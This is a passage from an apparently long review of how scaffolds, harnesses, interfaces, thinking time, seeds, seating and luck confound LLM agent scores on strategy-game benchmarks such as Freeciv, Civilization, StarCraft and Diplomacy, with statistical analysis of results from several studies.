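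Memory between games can change scores even more. Jin and colleagues gave every scaffold a module that analyzes each finished game and passes the lessons on to the next, then ran five successive games on the same map. HIMA rose from 31 to 81, CoS from 35 to 80 and SAGA from 57 to 90, while EpicStar fell from 23 to 17. Scores vary a lot between single games of Freeciv, but three gains of this size are hard to attribute to luck. Some of what the agents learned may have been specific to that map. Such a memory also makes each game depend on the earlier ones, so evaluators can't calculate error bars as simply as they can for MMLU, where each question is answered independently.

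### When wording decides whether a model can play at all

Diplomacy is a board game of alliances and conquest in Europe, and in its full-press form players can send each other any messages they like. The position is hard to describe in text, and earlier projects needed either frontier models or specially trained ones. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) used data from play to revise the description repeatedly, until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish matches without extra training. Larger models still played best, so the better description did not remove the differences in skill between models.

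A similar threshold appears in programming. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 350 real problems from software projects. In one set-up, the model GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a patch, a text format with strict rules about line numbers and context. In the other, it edited the files and the benchmark's own software produced the patch. Both set-ups used the OpenClaw harness. The agent solved 19.3% of the problems in the first and 71.2% in the second, mainly because 69.1% of the patches in the first failed to apply. GLM 5.1's main trouble was with the patch format, but a reader who saw only the 19.3% would conclude that it was poor at programming. Scores may similarly understate the ability of Freeciv agents that lose a third of their decisions to illegal orders.

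### A briefing that helps Kimi and hurts Sonnet

So far the scaffolds have mostly raised scores, but in CivBench V, Chen and colleagues found one that helped some models and hurt another. They compared two set-ups, Simple and Briefed. Under Simple, the strategist model reads the full game report every turn. Under Briefed, a weaker helper model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarizes the detailed sections on cities, military forces and recent events for the strategist. On busy turns, three copies of the helper write separate briefings on military, economic and diplomatic matters. The helpers are not allowed to recommend actions, but the strategist can tell them what to focus on next time.

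The helper model is the same for every strategist. Briefed also removes a few details from the strategist's own report, such as information about spies, though the helper on diplomacy still sees them. Overall it roughly halves what the strategist reads. Kimi-K2.5's input fell from 13.8 million to 7.5 million tokens per game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12.4 million to 5.3 million. The Elo ratings moved in opposite directions:

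| | Simple | Briefed | Effect of briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |
| Kimi minus Sonnet | −61 | +105 | |

Which model leads depends on the set-up. By the Elo formula, Sonnet has an expected result of 59% against Kimi when both use Simple, but Kimi has an expected result of 65% when both use Briefed. Kimi's average lead over the two set-ups, (−61 + 105)/2 = 22 points, does not show this reversal. The interaction contrast, the difference between the two effects of briefing, is much larger, at 67 − (−99) = 166 points.

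Chen and colleagues don't have a full explanation. Qwen-3.5 gained 75 points from briefing, and it and Kimi both gave their helpers many instructions, which suggests that a strategist benefits from actively managing its helpers. But Sonnet also gave many instructions and lost rating. Under Briefed, Sonnet spent 78% of its game time pursuing a scientific victory, up from 65%. It may have missed details from the full report that would have made it change course, though nobody has tested this.

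Sonnet's ratings are based on only 28 games, compared with 167 for Kimi, because Sonnet was expensive to run. The two models never played in the same game, so their ratings can be compared only through shared opponents. Some ratings in this study took a long time to settle. Qwen-3.5's rating under Simple started near 1550 and ended up around 1425 after 50 to 60 games, while Sonnet's under Simple settled within about 20. Sonnet's drop from Simple to Briefed is somewhat firmer evidence than the gap between Sonnet and Kimi, since both versions of Sonnet played in all 28 games and faced the same rivals. However, the two versions interfered with each other because both usually pursued the scientific victory.

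### Dividing the variation between model and harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a general way to describe results like these. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M under harness H. If every model runs under every harness, the variance of the scores splits into three parts:

Var(B) = V_model + V_harness + V_interaction

V_model is the variance of the models' averages, each taken over all harnesses. V_harness is the variance of the harnesses' averages, each taken over all models. V_interaction is what remains. For Kimi and Sonnet, the model averages lie 11 points either side of the overall mean and the set-up averages lie 8 points either side. The interaction then moves each score by another 41.5 points, a quarter of the 166-point contrast. Squaring these gives

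Var(B) = 121 + 64 + 1,722 = 1,907

so about 90% of the variance is interaction. That overstates the typical case, because these two models are an extreme pair. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, hardly changed under Briefed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and frontier models of comparable ability, changing the harness often affects scores at least as much as changing the model. They compare the variance across harnesses for each model, averaged over the models (HV), with the variance across models under each harness, averaged over the harnesses (MV).

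The test of this claim used GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 programming tasks under three harnesses. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The second summarized old steps and retried failed calls. The third added self-checks and could return to an earlier state after an error. Moving from the minimal harness to the third raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5% and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Under any one harness, the models were never more than 5 points apart. The variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models.

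Wang and colleagues, who work on medical tasks, later showed exactly what this ratio measures:

HV = V_harness + V_interaction

MV = V_model + V_interaction

HV and MV both include the interaction, so HV exceeds MV exactly when V_harness exceeds V_model. A ratio near 1 could mean that the model and the harness have equal and independent effects, or that almost all of the effect comes from their interaction. Kimi and Sonnet, with a ratio of 0.97, are close to the second case.

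In two other studies, the model accounted for more of the variance in scores than the harness did. Zheng and colleagues ran three models under seven general-purpose harnesses, three times each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 for each of the other two models. The gap between the best and worst model ranged from 17.8 to 33.0 points, depending on the harness. Wang and colleagues ran five open models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The table gives the shares of the variance. It leaves out one of the seven harnesses because Zheng and colleagues had tuned it on the test tasks.

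| Study | Models | Harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 with nearly equal ratings | 3, from minimal to full | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 of clearly different strength | 6 general-purpose | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open models of 26 to 120 billion parameters | 5 existing products | 58% | 12% | 12% |

(In Wang and colleagues' study, the remaining 18% is variation between repeated runs. The harnesses in all three studies include tools as well as scaffolds, so the harness shares don't isolate the scaffold.)

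The studies disagree largely because they compared different models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues chose models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, so differences between models could explain little of the variance. The harness still accounts for 71% of the variance when their minimal harness is excluded, so including it is not the main reason for the large harness effect. The choice of models also clearly affects Zheng and colleagues' result, where leaving out Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, raises the harness's share from 19% to about 35%.

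Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore seems reasonable for models close in ability, but it doesn't hold for agents in general. They said an experiment with comparable models in which MV exceeded HV would refute their claim. Neither of the other studies is quite such an experiment, because their models differ too much. On a Freeciv leaderboard, then, a scaffold is unlikely to hide the difference between a very weak model and a very strong one, but it can easily determine the order of the top few.

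Stronger models may also depend less on their scaffolds. The spread between harnesses in Zheng and colleagues' study was more than twice as large for the weakest model as for the other two, and SAGA's lead in Freeciv was larger with GPT-4o-mini than with Doubao-Seed-1.8. Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will solve the problem, noting that developers have kept building more elaborate harnesses as models improved. Both could be true, since a strong model can do without some kinds of help and still gain from others. Qwen3-8B is far below the frontier, so the 5.6-point spread in Freeciv probably overstates how much the same scaffolds would affect a leading model's score. Sonnet's result also points to a risk that a scaffold meant to help a strong model will hinder it.

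### Is the scaffold part of what should be measured?

One reply is that nobody uses a model without a scaffold. A company choosing a coding assistant buys the model and its harness together, so it needs a score for the pair. Chen and colleagues take a similar view of CivBench V, comparing the set-up to the pen or keyboard in a written exam, which also affects the result a little. Zhang and colleagues accept the argument for deployed products. They object only when people treat scores for pairs as a ranking of models, and they ask benchmark authors to publish harness details so that readers can tell what differed.

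The reply is weaker for Freeciv than for coding. Few people will ever need an agent to play Freeciv, and most readers of the scores want to know whether a model can plan over a long period in some other job, where it will have a different scaffold. Even for someone who wants the best pair of model and scaffold, testing every model on one shared scaffold can give the wrong answer. Sonnet leads Kimi by 61 points when both use Simple and trails by 105 when both use Briefed. When each model uses the scaffold that suits it better, they tie, with Kimi at 1503 and Sonnet at 1497.

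## How do tools, the view of the game and thinking time change the result?

Besides the scaffold, a game score depends on the interface, including how long the agent can think before the game moves on. MMLU involves few interface choices, because the model sees the whole question and the question stays the same while the model thinks. In a strategy game, these choices can change which skill the score measures.

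### An agent that sees only what it asks for

In CivBench VI, 27 of the 76 tools only retrieve information. The overview tool returns a few lines of text with the turn, score, income, current research and number of cities. The units tool lists the agent's units and any enemies nearby. Wilkinson's *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* shows a position where an enemy man-at-arms stands two tiles away. The agent finds out only if it calls the units tool that turn.

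A person playing Civilization VI sees much of the game state without asking, through the minimap, notification banners and moving units. The agent sees only what it queries, a limitation Wilkinson calls the "sensorium effect". In one game, the agent played as India and built a dominant science economy while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

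Andrews and colleagues measured how often agents looked at the wider state of the game:

monitoring rate = strategic monitoring calls / all calls except infrastructure calls, such as ending the turn

Over 23 games, each of the four models had a monitoring rate between 0.96% and 2.13%. These rates are low, but an agent that followed its instructions perfectly might not score much higher. The playbook suggests three checks every 20 turns: on diplomacy, on progress towards each kind of victory and on the spread of religion. That makes 45 calls in a 300-turn game, which is 1.5% of the total for an agent that makes 3,000 calls.

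The timing of the checks is better evidence. The playbook recommends checking victory progress every 20 turns, but the agents checked every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 of the 23 games, and in all 20 a check would have exposed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those losses, the agent didn't check during the last 20 turns. These eight were four of GPT-5.4's eight defeats, three of Claude Opus 4.6's six and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five. Kimi-K2.5 did check during that period in its only defeat.

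The agent did check in the other 12 defeats, so checking isn't enough to save a game. Nobody knows how many of the eight games without a check it would have saved. The agents also don't seem to have checked more often as the danger grew. An agent that checked every 30 turns regardless of the position would check during two thirds of all 20-turn windows, and these agents did so in 12 of 20, or 60%.

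### Is the model at fault, or the interface?

The argument for blaming the models is that the tools worked and the instructions were clear. The playbook, which was more than 200 lines long, included warnings that the agent would know only what it queried and would not see a religious victory unless it checked for one. The agents also failed to carry out many of their own written plans, which is hard to blame on hidden information.

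One objection to the interface is that the agent has to query for information a human player gets without asking, and each query takes time and fills up the context. Early versions of the playbook also contained hard rules, such as spending gold before ending the turn whenever it exceeded 500, but Andrews and colleagues softened these into advice to allow more natural play. An agent that ignored the advice on turn 200 therefore failed less seriously than if it had broken a rule.

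Which view is right depends on what the score is for. Whether an agent remembers to look matters if it will watch over a system that sends no alerts. In a test of planning, however, forgetting to look confounds the score, because a model could plan a campaign very well and still lose to a threat it never saw.

Experimenters could run an ablation, a test that changes only one part of the set-up, by adding victory progress to the text every agent receives at the start of a turn. Andrews and colleagues suggest interfaces of this kind for future work but haven't run the comparison. If agents stopped missing warnings with this change but still lost as often, forgetting to look was not the cause of their losses.

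CivBench V reports victory progress to its strategists every turn, but they still tended to react late. Chen and colleagues found that most models changed their victory target between two and six times a game, usually when their estimated chance of winning was already well below one in eight, the average for an eight-player game. The built-in AI changed target about 20 times. This is only weak evidence that showing agents more information would not help in CivBench VI, because the game, most of the models and the agent's job are all different.

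The playbook might narrow the differences between models. It sets targets for expansion, including two cities by turn 40 and four or five by turn 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both averaged 4.67 cities at turn 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.00. City counts varied more between games of the same model than between models. The models may be equally good at judging when to expand, or they may all have been following the same advice. With so few games, chance could also hide a real difference. Without a playbook, many games might never have finished. Only 4 of 19 early development runs reached a natural end, although those runs had a cruder set-up in other ways too.

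### Telling the player the rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of how information affects results in simpler games. It has 70 small text games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by experiment. In one, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70. When given a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no strategic advice, it beat 69.

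Neither the model nor the games had changed. The score mostly measures how well a model discovers the rules when it has no description, and how well it applies known rules when it has one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already close to perfect at applying known rules. Freeciv agents are somewhere in between, because their training data probably included something about the game and scaffolds such as BaseLang let them search a manual. A low score could therefore come from not knowing a rule or from planning badly.

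*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of hints by running each model twice on 25 classic text adventures, once with the game's official hints and once without. The agent has no outside tools and keeps its full history for up to 500 steps. Hints don't remove every difficulty. The paper describes models that struggled to climb down a cliff because they could not reverse the directions they had used to climb up, even though those directions were still in the context.

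### Who moves the units?

In CivBench V, the model sets 34 weights that steer the game's built-in AI, which controls the units, so tactical skill is the same for every model. This keeps a model with good plans from losing through poor unit control. Chen and colleagues argue that strategy would otherwise be very hard to measure, since language models struggle with tactics.

Delegation also keeps the scores of weak agents from falling very low. Chen and colleagues included a null agent, which resets the strategic weights to their baseline every turn and picks technologies and policies at random. It was rated 1339, against 1500 for the built-in AI with its own strategy module, which gives it an expected score of 28% against the built-in AI under the Elo formula. The best language model set-up was rated 1503, so in this experiment language models added at most 164 points over the null agent.

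It isn't obvious what an offense weight of 75 will make the built-in AI do, and models often changed a weight slightly and watched what happened. A model might therefore raise its rating by learning how the weights affect the built-in AI, without understanding any better how to win. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounding factor, but point out that real leaders don't control every detail of how others carry out their decisions either.

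In Qi and colleagues' CivRealm, by contrast, the agent commands the units itself. The Freeciv agent in *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games, also chooses an action for each unit or city from a list. The instruction to choose only from that list appears three times in the prompt, in slightly different words.

In the scaffold comparison by Liu and colleagues, illegal orders made up as much as 41.6% of Qwen3-8B's decisions. Training on Freeciv cut that share to between 0.1% and 0.5% and raised the model's score well above what any scaffold achieved. The fact that both changes followed training does not establish that illegal orders had been holding the model back.

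Rejected orders can't explain most of the gap between direct prompting and the trained model. Of the five scaffolds, direct prompting had both the lowest rejection rate and the lowest score, and SAGA had the highest of both. Even if every rejected order under direct prompting had gone through, the score probably wouldn't have tripled to the trained model's level. The trained model must also have learned to choose better legal actions. An illegal-action rate helps identify a badly fitted interface, but it doesn't measure strategic skill.

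### When the software does all the work

An interface can do so much of a task that the model no longer matters. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which is a data task rather than a game. The agent must fetch every page of a set of trade records from a service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result.

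They define three levels according to who makes the decisions:

| Level | What the software does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries after faults, fetches all pages, removes duplicates, submits | Fills in a few blanks, such as which query to run |
| L1 | Fetches pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a fault |
| L2 | Provides the basic tools | Everything else |

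At L0, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, which differ almost tenfold in size, scored the same on every seed of one task.

The scoring program was also faulty. It checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were correct, so a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. Fixing the scorer alone did not separate the models, because they all submitted the same data at L0. Moving to L2 alone did not separate them either, because the old scorer did not distinguish good submissions from bad ones. With both changes, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

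Zhang, Motaali and colleagues turn this into a condition that any benchmark can check. Let D_claimed be the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure, and D_model the decisions that the model actually makes. The score can support the claim only if

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

so that every decision in the claim is one the model makes. CivBench V meets this condition fairly well as a test of strategy, but would fail it as a test of playing Civilization V, since the built-in AI does the fighting.

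Meeting the condition isn't enough, because models also have to make different choices and those choices have to affect the result. L1 failed here because the models never chose to skip in 120 attempts, so the decision that the researchers had isolated could not distinguish between them. For a game, the obvious check is to play it with simple scripts first. CivBench V does this with its null agent, and the 161-point gap between that agent and the built-in AI shows that strategic decisions affect the result. CivBench VI has no scripted player that uses the same 76 tools, so nobody knows how well an agent could do there without a language model.

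Giving the model every decision also makes its failures harder to interpret. At L2 the model has to write out the whole cleaned set of records, so a weak model may score zero because it copied them badly, even if it handled the faults sensibly. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the copying or the handling of faults was to blame. The same problem arises when a Freeciv agent has to command every unit, since it can lose a city by mishandling the defenders even if its plan was good.

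### StarCraft against the clock

Civilization and Freeciv, as these benchmarks run them, wait for the model to finish thinking. StarCraft does not, since it is a real-time strategy game in which both sides build and fight continuously. Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, had models play it live through coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code. Two OpenAI models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, each played 18 games at three settings of reasoning effort:

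| Model | Effort | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Astra | medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Astra | extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |

Both models took fewer actions when they thought more. Astra won more games with more thinking, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse at the highest thinking setting than at the others. Swerdlow noticed that older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and lost their bases while they deliberated. Newer ones sometimes did the same. In one extreme case, Grok 4.6 produced more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning during a 43-minute game, but gave only six batches of commands and never built a combat unit.

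This would be an interaction between effort and model, but 18 games are too few to establish it. GPT-5.6 Sol's best and worst records differ by only two wins. Even a gap as large as Astra's improvement from 14–4 to 18–0 would appear about one time in ten if effort made no difference. The table does clearly show the trade-off between thinking and acting. GSM8K has no such trade-off, because the problem doesn't change while the model thinks.

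In a live game, the speed of the company's servers also affects the score, so the same model would presumably play worse when they are slow. Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level, so the ranking may reflect which model made the fewest basic mistakes.

*From Winning to Understanding* reduces the role of speed in another real-time game, Red Alert. The model gives a limited number of high-level orders at long intervals, and ordinary software carries them out. As in CivBench V, execution is the same for every model, which makes the models easier to compare but leaves out much of what makes the game hard.

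### The same game, as a programming test

StarSkirmish gives a model one hour to write a C++ program. During that hour, the model can compile the program, play practice games and read reports on them. The program then plays without any help from the model. In version 0.2, each model writes five programs, with an hour for each, and every program plays 234 games against a fixed set of 13 opponents, ten of which are competitive programs written by people.

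Slow thinking no longer causes the player to lose its base, but it leaves less time for practice. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 out of 100 after practising almost entirely against weaker opponents. The skills involved are programming and learning from experiments, which have little in common with reacting to an attack in time. Astra came first in both benchmarks, but a model could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

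The choice of a one-hour limit also affects the result. McPheeters (2026) notes in *StarSkirmish Bench*, the report on version 0.1, that the strongest reasoning models now gain significantly from more than an hour. A longer limit might widen their lead. In version 0.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place. In version 0.2, GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead, and Claude Opus 5.5 was level with two other models behind GPT-6.1 Sol.

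McPheeters switched to each laboratory's own coding tool, but also raised the reasoning effort from high to the maximum each model offered, changed the scoring and stopped the models' programs from playing each other. Any of these changes could have caused the gap, and comparing the two versions can't show which one did.

### Spending limits and short memories

Turn-based games have budgets too, even though the game doesn't advance until the player moves. DiG-bench counts a run as a loss if it reaches its limit on money or time. The limit was $200 per game for most of the commercial models, $100 for GPT-5.5, and 12 hours for the open models. The service that hosted GPT-5.5 also limited its context to 272,000 tokens, although the model's maker allows a million. When a long game overflowed the context, the harness deleted the oldest steps, which the player needs as a record of its experiments.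 This happened in 6.1% of runs, mostly with GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B.

These limits differ from model to model, so they are confounders. Their effect may be small, but Battleday and colleagues didn't measure it. A Civilization benchmark would have to set its limits more carefully, because one full game of CivBench VI costs between $31 and $229, and a $200 limit would cut off the most expensive games before the end.

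Richer tools don't always help. Battleday and colleagues compared a basic harness, which passes the game's text to the model and returns its move, with agentic harnesses, in which the model can also write and run code and manage its own notes. On the 20 hardest games, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did no better with the agentic harness than with the basic one, even though Kimi K3 had nearly four times as much context in the agentic condition. Most models played each game only once, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. But these games fit on a line or two of text, and a file system is of little use to a player who hasn't guessed the rule. The same tools might matter much more in Freeciv, where a player has to keep track of dozens of cities and units.

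## How much of a result is luck in the map, the seat and the dice?

Two games of Freeciv with the same model, scaffold and interface can end very differently. MMLU has more than 14,000 separate questions, which limits the effect of luck and keeps the standard error of a score to about a quarter of a point. A game of Freeciv may involve thousands of decisions, but a lucky start can affect all of them, and the game gives only one result.

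### What a seed controls

Luck enters a strategy game in at least five ways. Fixing the game's seeds fully removes only the luck of the map.

| Source of luck | Example | Does fixing the seeds control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Good farmland near the first city | Yes |
| Seat or nation | Starting in the crowded corner of the map | Only if the evaluator also fixes who starts where |
| Combat and other rolls | A defender survives a battle it should have lost | Only while the games stay the same |
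| Opponents' random choices | A rival attacks this neighbour and not that one | Only while the games stay the same |
| The model's sampling | The same prompt produces a different order | No |

*Server options*, a guide to Freeciv 2.2, shows how much of the game is left to chance. A default map has 50 tribal villages, and a unit that enters one may find a free technology or a band of barbarians. Spies have a base success rate of 80%, and each building in a captured city has a 20% chance of being destroyed. The settings can reduce some of this luck. For example, one map generator puts players on islands, which the guide calls "fairer but boring".

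Freeciv has separate seeds for the map and the game, and the program chooses any seed that is set to zero. According to *Correct gameseed and mapseed help* (Lindqvist, 2021), the program derives the map from the game seed if the map seed is zero, and the map is completely random if both are zero. An experimenter who sets neither seed therefore gets a new map every game.

Fixing a game's seed doesn't control the randomness in the language model. Evaluators can set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most probable next token each time, but this doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. *ContractBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with deadlines and limits on how often they can send requests. It uses temperature zero, a simulated clock and seeds for every random element outside the model. Repeated runs still differed, mostly on eight of its 33 tasks, where the agent had to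 make close timing decisions.

### Why the same seed gives different games

A computer game usually gets its random numbers from a formula. The formula's starting value, called the seed, determines the whole list of numbers in advance, and each random event uses the next number on the list.

Suppose the list of random numbers begins 0.91, 0.34, and a rival captures a city if the number drawn for the battle is below 0.5. Model A fortifies the city. The battle uses the first number, 0.91, and the city holds. Model B also fortifies the city, but first sends an explorer into a village. The village uses 0.91, so the battle uses 0.34 and the city falls. The explorer took no part in the battle, but sending it into the village used up a number and changed the result.

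Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same problem in epidemic simulations. Adding a vaccine with no effect can change who falls ill, because checking whether the vaccine worked uses up random numbers. The average over many seeds is still correct, but comparisons between two runs with the same seed fail, because the same event no longer gets the same random number in both.

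Liu and colleagues can replay Freeciv games only because they repeat the agent's actions as well as the seed. CivBench VI fixes both the map seed and the game seed, but Andrews and colleagues note that games can still play out differently. Chen and colleagues consider it infeasible to reproduce a CivBench V game exactly.

### The same player in every seat

An evaluator can measure how much the seat affects the result by having identical players fill every seat. OverGrid's *When the arena lies, do not add more games* reports this test for a territory board game, using copies of one deterministic, rule-based player in 360 games on 30 maps. In two-player games that ended with the territory complete, the stronger seat won 67.4% and the weaker 32.6%. With six players, the best seat won 40.6% and the worst 1.0%, compared with an equal share of 16.7%.

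If model A always had the stronger seat in the two-player game, it would appear about 126 Elo points better than an equally good model B.

These figures overstate the effect of the game's rules because they partly reflect two bugs that the developers found later. The program gave players different lists of moves depending on their side of a mirrored board, and it sometimes ended a game before everyone had had the same number of turns. OverGrid stopped using the data to rank players. The figures are also imprecise, since only 248 games ended with the territory complete, or about 50 for each number of players. With 50 games, the 67.4% could easily be off by 13 points. Still, a model in a bad seat is at the same disadvantage whether the rules or a bug made the seat bad, and the test with identical players exposed the problem.

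Seats don't matter this much in every game. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of seating order when Civilization V's built-in AI played against itself. The nation mattered more, and although they assigned nations at random, some agents still got better ones more often. They therefore estimated each nation's effect and removed it from the results. Without this correction, agents would have ranked two or three places higher or lower.

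Rotating the seats is a simpler remedy, which removes the bias from seats but leaves plenty of noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, ran 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games, with each agent appearing equally often in each seat. GPT-5.6 Sol outranked 75.6% of its opponents in one harness and 75.4% in another. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.6 to 9.3 points, even with 120 matches in each harness.

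### How long a good start lasts

Liu and colleagues give indirect evidence about starting luck in Freeciv. They took pairs of games whose final scores differed by at least six points and checked whether the player with the higher score partway through also finished ahead. Using scores from turns 50 to 69, this was true for 96% of pairs from different starting positions but only 78% of pairs from the same position.

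Their explanation is that an agent with a good start tends to get ahead and stay ahead. When both agents have the same start, a lead must come from their decisions or from later luck, and it is less likely to last. The comparison doesn't show how many points a good start is worth, and it leaves out games in which the agent was eliminated. But it suggests that an agent's score on a single map depends partly on the map.

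Comparisons of training methods also depend on luck in the training seed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method, changing only the seed. In one phase of training, their method raised the average Freeciv score by 7.4 points in the first run and 3.9 in the second, but lowered it by 0.4 in the third. The standard method, which rewards only the final score, raised it by about 7 points in every run. With only one run per method, the study could have found that their method tied with the standard one or clearly lost to it, even though each average came from 360 games.

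### Three wins in 23 games

A small number of long games gives only a rough estimate of an agent's win rate. In CivBench VI, the agents won three of 23 games, or 13%. Two standard errors either side of 13% would give a range from −1% to 27%, but a win rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a better formula for small counts, gives about 5% to 32%. The estimate is still uncertain when a model wins no games. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of small video games, reports a Wilson interval of 0% to 13% for models that won none of 25 games.

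The wins in CivBench VI were unevenly divided:

| Model | Games | Wins | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 7% to 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 0% to 32% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% to 79% |

Andrews and colleagues tested whether this division could be luck. The three wins could fall among the 23 games in 1,771 ways, all equally likely if the models were equally good. Of these, 939 produce a division at least as improbable as the real one. That gives p = 939/1,771 = 0.530, so a division like this is ordinary for equally good models.

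The models may still differ in skill, but the test couldn't detect a difference in 23 games. The schedule was also slightly uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each played two of their eight games in a harder scenario that allowed only military victory, and nobody won there. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.5 never played it.

### Which measurements separate the models?

A win or a loss is a crude measurement, so Andrews and colleagues also looked at 13 others, such as the number of cities. They used the intraclass correlation to see how much each one depended on the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the formula for agent evaluations:

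ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between models, and V_within is the variance between repeated games by the same model. An ICC of 1 means results differ between models but each model gets the same result every time. An ICC of 0 means knowing which model played doesn't help predict the result.

| Measurement in the main CivBench VI scenario | ICC |
|---|---|
| Share of land explored by turn 100 | 0.717 |
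| Share of land explored by turn 50 | 0.458 |
| Science output at the end | 0.039 |
| Cities at turn 100 | −0.124 |
| Cities at the end | −0.170 |

For the final score, the ICC was also near zero or negative. An estimated variance can be negative, although a true variance can't, because the calculation subtracts the difference between the models' averages that luck alone should produce. If the averages differ by less than that, the estimate falls below zero, which is best read as no evidence of a difference between models.

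These games all used the same scenario, with the same map and game seeds, so different maps can't explain why results varied so much within each model. The variation must come from the model's sampling, the choices that follow from it, and the dice rolls, which no longer match between games once the choices differ.

The ICC also gives a rough idea of how many games an average needs. The reliability of an average over k games is

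R = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the reliability of a single game's result. Final science output has an ICC of 0.039, so it takes about 62 games to match the reliability of one game on a measure with an ICC of 0.717.

The exploration result needs some caution because it was the best of 13 measurements, and its p-value of 0.0065 rises to about 0.08 after a standard correction for 13 tests. It may also be weak evidence about strategy. The playbook recommends setting a scout to explore automatically and sets exploration targets, so the models may differ mainly in whether they followed this advice.

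*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* points out that a few disastrous runs can also lower the ICC by inflating V_within, because the calculation squares each deviation. In Freeciv, a few games in which the agent lost its capital on turn 15 could hide a consistent difference in all the others. Looking at individual games before averaging them would reveal this.

### How ratings and rerun scores move

Chen and colleagues checked how quickly ratings settle in CivBench V. For each agent, they started with all the games it did not play in, then added its games one at a time in the order played, recalculating its rating after each.

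Under the Simple set-up, Qwen-3.5's rating fell from about 1550 early on to 1425 at the end, which lowered its expected result against the built-in AI from 57% to 39%. Stopping early would therefore have made the model appear to beat the built-in AI. Kimi-K2.5's rating was unstable for about 40 games and took 50 to 60 to settle.

Some of this settling is automatic, because the sixtieth game moves an average much less than the third does. Each curve also shows only one order of the games, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating may have settled sooner because the model plays consistently or because its early games happened to be typical.

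Few studies run the same agent again and report how much its score changes. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a game in which models drive tractors and decide whether to spend fuel to avoid animals. The score is the share of encounters in which the model drives over the animal, so it measures a preference rather than skill at the game. Each model plays 30 seeds.

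Three runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same day differed by up to 6.4 points. Its main result was 38.7% over 282 encounters, and chance alone would typically make three runs of that size differ by about 5 points, so the difference is unremarkable. Repeating two models' tests six weeks later moved their scores by about one point. Changing the company that served the model moved Claude Sonnet 5's score by 1.2 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3. The prompt mattered far more than any of these. Removing four lines about how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39% to about 4%.

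Brazilek and colleagues count each 30-seed test as 30 observations, even if it includes hundreds of decisions. An animal the model spares can block its way again later, so the decisions within a game aren't independent. By the same reasoning, a game of Freeciv with thousands of orders counts as one observation.

Scores on individual games can vary much more. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reran one unchanged agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules. The standard deviation of its score between runs was 18.8 points in the median game and 30.8 points in the most variable game.

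### How many games are enough?

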